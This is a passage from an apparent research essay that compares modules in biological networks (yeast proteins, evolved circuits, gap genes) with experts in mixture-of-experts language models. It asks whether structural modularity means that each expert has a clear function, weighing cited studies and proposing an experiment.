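A network can also have the opposite mismatch, with clear structural modules that don't correspond to functions. Wang and Zhang (2007), in *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks*, looked for modules among the proteins of baker's yeast, using a table of which proteins bind to each other. They divided the proteins into groups to get the highest modularity score, $Q$, then checked whether proteins in the same group had the same function, using 17 broad categories such as cell type differentiation.

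Some experiments pull out a whole complex of proteins without showing which ones bind to each other. Databases may then record every pair in the complex as bound, which creates a dense module by assumption. Wang and Zhang therefore repeated the analysis without those inferred links.

| | With inferred links | Without inferred links |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 7,260 | 6,403 |
| $Q$ in yeast | 0.66 | 0.65 |
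| Average $Q$ after random rewiring | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Modules found | 26 | 22 |
| Modules with an over-represented function | 16 | 7 |
| Variation in shared membership explained by shared function | 0.08% | 0.007% |

Both networks are clearly more modular than expected by chance, but their modules correspond only weakly to function. The percentages in the last row would be low even if every module had a single function. Suppose there are 20 equal modules and five functions, each of which fills four modules. Most pairs of proteins with the same function would then be in different modules, and shared function would explain only 21% of the variation in whether two proteins share a module. The measured percentages are still hundreds of times lower than 21%.

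The modules also differed between species. Fruit fly modules were no more similar to yeast modules than expected by chance, although many individual links were conserved. Forty-five links joined matching pairs of proteins in both species, compared with an average of 0.6 after random rewiring.

Wang and Zhang then showed how such modules could arise without any benefit. They simulated a network that grows by gene duplication. Each step copies a random protein with all its links, then deletes some of the duplicated links so that the copies diverge. After 300 steps, $Q$ was 0.67, about as far above chance as in the yeast network without inferred links. The simulation doesn't model what proteins do, so its modules can't reflect function.

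Wang and Zhang estimate that their yeast data cover only 25% to 50% of the real links, so better data might reveal better modules. They also accept that protein complexes are probably functional units, so removing inferred links may hide genuine modules even though it gets rid of an artifact. They say that the cell's functions are modular. Their evidence is against finding those functions by looking for dense clusters of links.

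The same method seems to work better for metabolism. Wang and Zhang cite an earlier study by Guimerà and Amaral, in which enzymes linked to many modules were less likely to disappear during evolution. This suggests that metabolic modules do matter.

Similar patterns of interaction may also be a better guide to modules than dense clusters. Pinkert, Schultz and Reichardt (2010), in *Protein Interaction Networks*, group proteins that interact with the rest of the network in similar ways. Two proteins that bind the same three partners but never each other could then belong to the same group. This approach suits experts better, because experts in the same layer have no direct connections to one another.

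### When evolution produced matching modules

Structure and function also match in many cases. *Evolution of Modularity*, a forum post that summarizes a chapter of Uri Alon's textbook on systems biology, gives several examples. Parts of proteins can keep their function when researchers attach them to other proteins, and altering specific genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs. Evolution sometimes produces such parts and sometimes doesn't, and this difference needs explaining.

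Nadav Kashtan and Alon addressed this in 2005 by evolving simulated logic circuits. When the goal stayed the same, the circuits evolved to meet it but were not modular. The researchers then changed the goal every 20 generations, with each new goal combining the same subproblems differently. Under these "modularly varying goals", the circuits developed modules that matched the subproblems.

The goals "is there an object on the left and on the right?" and "is there an object on the left or on the right?" show why this works. Suppose a circuit detects left and right objects separately, giving 1 for each object it finds, and a final unit adds the two results. With a threshold of 1.5 the circuit answers the "and" question, and with a threshold of 0.5 it answers the "or" question. Switching goals requires changing only the threshold, whereas a circuit that mixes the two sides from the start may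 need many changes. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later explained how such goals can produce modules and speed up evolution, using a model simple enough to study with equations.

Jiménez and colleagues point out that these modules matched the subproblems rather than the goals. In the example, one part would handle the left side and another the right, but "and" and "or" would not have separate parts. Someone who expected one module per goal would miss this structure, much as someone looking for experts in whole subjects might miss experts that perform smaller operations.

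Varying goals don't always increase modularity. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only when goals change at certain rates, and that it can fail in other types of network. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulations in which modularity did not increase when the target alternated, even when only half of it changed.

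Another explanation is that connections take material and energy to build and maintain, so evolution may favor networks with fewer or shorter ones. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested this on small networks that had to answer the "and" question about an image of eight pixels. In 50 trials of 25,000 generations each, selection favored only correct answers. In another 50 of the same length, it also favored a lower total of squared connection lengths, although this second criterion affected selection only a quarter of the time.

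| | Correct answers only | Correct answers and connection costs |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with separate units that solve the left and right subproblems perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

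For the last two rows, Clune and colleagues used networks that had already solved the first question perfectly, so the faster adaptation did not come from a better start. Counting connections instead of measuring their length had a similar effect, so the result doesn't depend on the layout of the pixels either.

Still, even with connection costs, in 44% of the trials the left and right inputs didn't end up in different modules. Connection costs also raised modularity on a task that can't be divided into subproblems, in which the network had to report whether any four pixels were on. A high $Q$ can therefore result from connection costs rather than from separate functions.

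### What selection had to reward

Selecting networks only for correct answers was not enough to make structural modules match functional ones. Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of modularity and connection cost, and found networks that performed perfectly at many levels of modularity. If a modular and a non-modular network answer equally well, selection for correct answers does not favor the modular one. Modular networks needed a further advantage, either lower connection costs or faster adaptation to a new goal. The task also had to contain subproblems that separate parts of the network could solve.

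Task structure alone doesn't provide that advantage. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) gave networks tasks that combined small problems into larger ones. The networks developed a matching hierarchy of modules only when selection penalized connections.

Ordinary mixture-of-experts (MoE) training rewards good predictions and an even spread of work across experts. Neither objective penalizes an expert for reading another direction of the residual stream or taking on an unrelated function. Many developers also use weight decay, which penalizes the squared size of the weights rather than the number of connections. Suppose a unit can get a total input of 1 through one connection with a weight of 1 or through two with weights of 0.5, all carrying the same signal. The squared weights sum to 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so weight decay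 favors two connections, whereas a fixed penalty per connection would favor one.

| | One connection | Two connections |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per connection | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | 0.5 |

When two connections can do the same job, a penalty for each connection favors using only one. Weight decay favors using both, so it may encourage a network to spread a function over more connections.

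It is harder to say whether language models face modularly varying goals. Text combines the same subproblems in many ways. For example, a model has to close brackets in both chemistry papers and computer code. But the model learns from a mixture of text and can use the context to tell which combination it needs. Kashtan and Alon's circuits had to change their connections each time the goal changed, so those that were easy to change had an advantage. A model that trains on all its text together doesn't benefit in the same way from being easy to change.

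Each expert in an MoE model learns only from the tokens it receives, a source of separation that most of these evolved networks lack. But that doesn't ensure that an expert's functions will be related.

### How far the comparison holds

In several of the biological cases, researchers had to infer the modules. When Wang and Zhang removed about a tenth of the yeast links, the share of modules with an over-represented function fell from 62% to 32%. A poor match between structure and function may therefore mean only that the inferred boundaries are wrong. That can't happen with the experts in a neural network, because their boundaries are known exactly.

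This makes evidence of a mismatch in an MoE model easier to interpret, but it doesn't make a match more likely. Wang and Zhang searched for the division that best fit the network's links, whereas engineers draw the boundaries between experts before training. Knowing the parts exactly doesn't remove the problem either, since researchers can identify every one of the crab's stomach neurons and still find some that belong to both rhythms.

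Functions remain uncertain in both fields. Clune and colleagues knew that their task had a left half and a right half, so they could check for a part that handled each. Nobody has a complete list of the subproblems in predicting text, so researchers have to propose functions for experts. A bad proposal can make a good module appear to mix several functions, as the wrong boundaries can in yeast.

Training also differs from evolution. Mutations are random, and selection acts on the performance of the whole network. A modular network has an advantage because a mutation in one part is less likely to damage another. Gradient descent calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error, so it can coordinate changes across the network. That protection is therefore less important in training, and this reason for modules to evolve may apply only weakly to a language model.

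Whether a network becomes modular can depend as much on how it changes as on its goal. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) found that mutations that add random numbers to connection strengths usually don't produce modules. If a connection has fallen to zero, the next such mutation will probably restore it. Gradient descent also changes weights by addition, though not at random, so we can't assume the result carries over.

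The gap genes are perhaps the closest parallel to an MoE model. Only some of them matter at each position in the embryo, just as only some of the experts run on each token. The useful modules in the embryo were overlapping groups of active genes, which is a reason to look for groups of experts rather than single ones. But the embryo has only four gap genes and a known sequence of positions. A layer with 128 experts allows far more groups, and we have no similar map of the text to show where one group should take over from another.

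We also can't infer from these cases how often structure and function match in nature. Payne and Wagner, Jiménez and colleagues, and Clune and colleagues all studied simulated networks. Researchers choose real systems partly because they are interesting, which favors neurons that switch between rhythms.

Researchers can run a language model on the same text thousands of times and remove any expert, replace it or force the model to use it, while keeping everything else the same. Biologists can rarely repeat an experiment on the same embryo, and they can't restore it exactly to its earlier state. When an experiment on experts conflicts with a biological precedent, the experiment should count for more because it tests the experts directly.

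### Which readings of "implies" survive

The biological cases refute the claim that architectural modularity implies explanatory modularity, if "implies" means that separate parts must always explain a network's behavior. An MoE layer with identical experts already refuted it, but that example was artificial. The yeast proteins suggest that structural modules can arise in a real organism without matching functions, and the crab's neurons show that known parts need not each have a single function.

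The second reading, that ordinary training usually makes experts explanatory, remains open. The precedents weaken one argument for it, that a network will develop matching modules simply because they would be a sensible way to solve the task. In the simulations, such modules usually appeared only when some pressure besides the need for correct answers favored them. Training an MoE model may include such a pressure, for example because experts learn from different tokens, but we can't infer its strength from biology.

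The precedents support the third reading, that designers can deliberately make structural and functional modules match, although only in very small networks with tasks that divide neatly. Researchers could try the same approach on the hidden-cause task of Mankash and colleagues by penalizing each expert for every hidden-state coordinate it reads or writes. They could then check whether removing an expert harms predictions for fewer causes than it does without the penalty. They should also run a version in which the causes can't be handled separately. If the penalty made experts look equally modular in both versions, it would have simplified the wiring without making the experts easier to explain.
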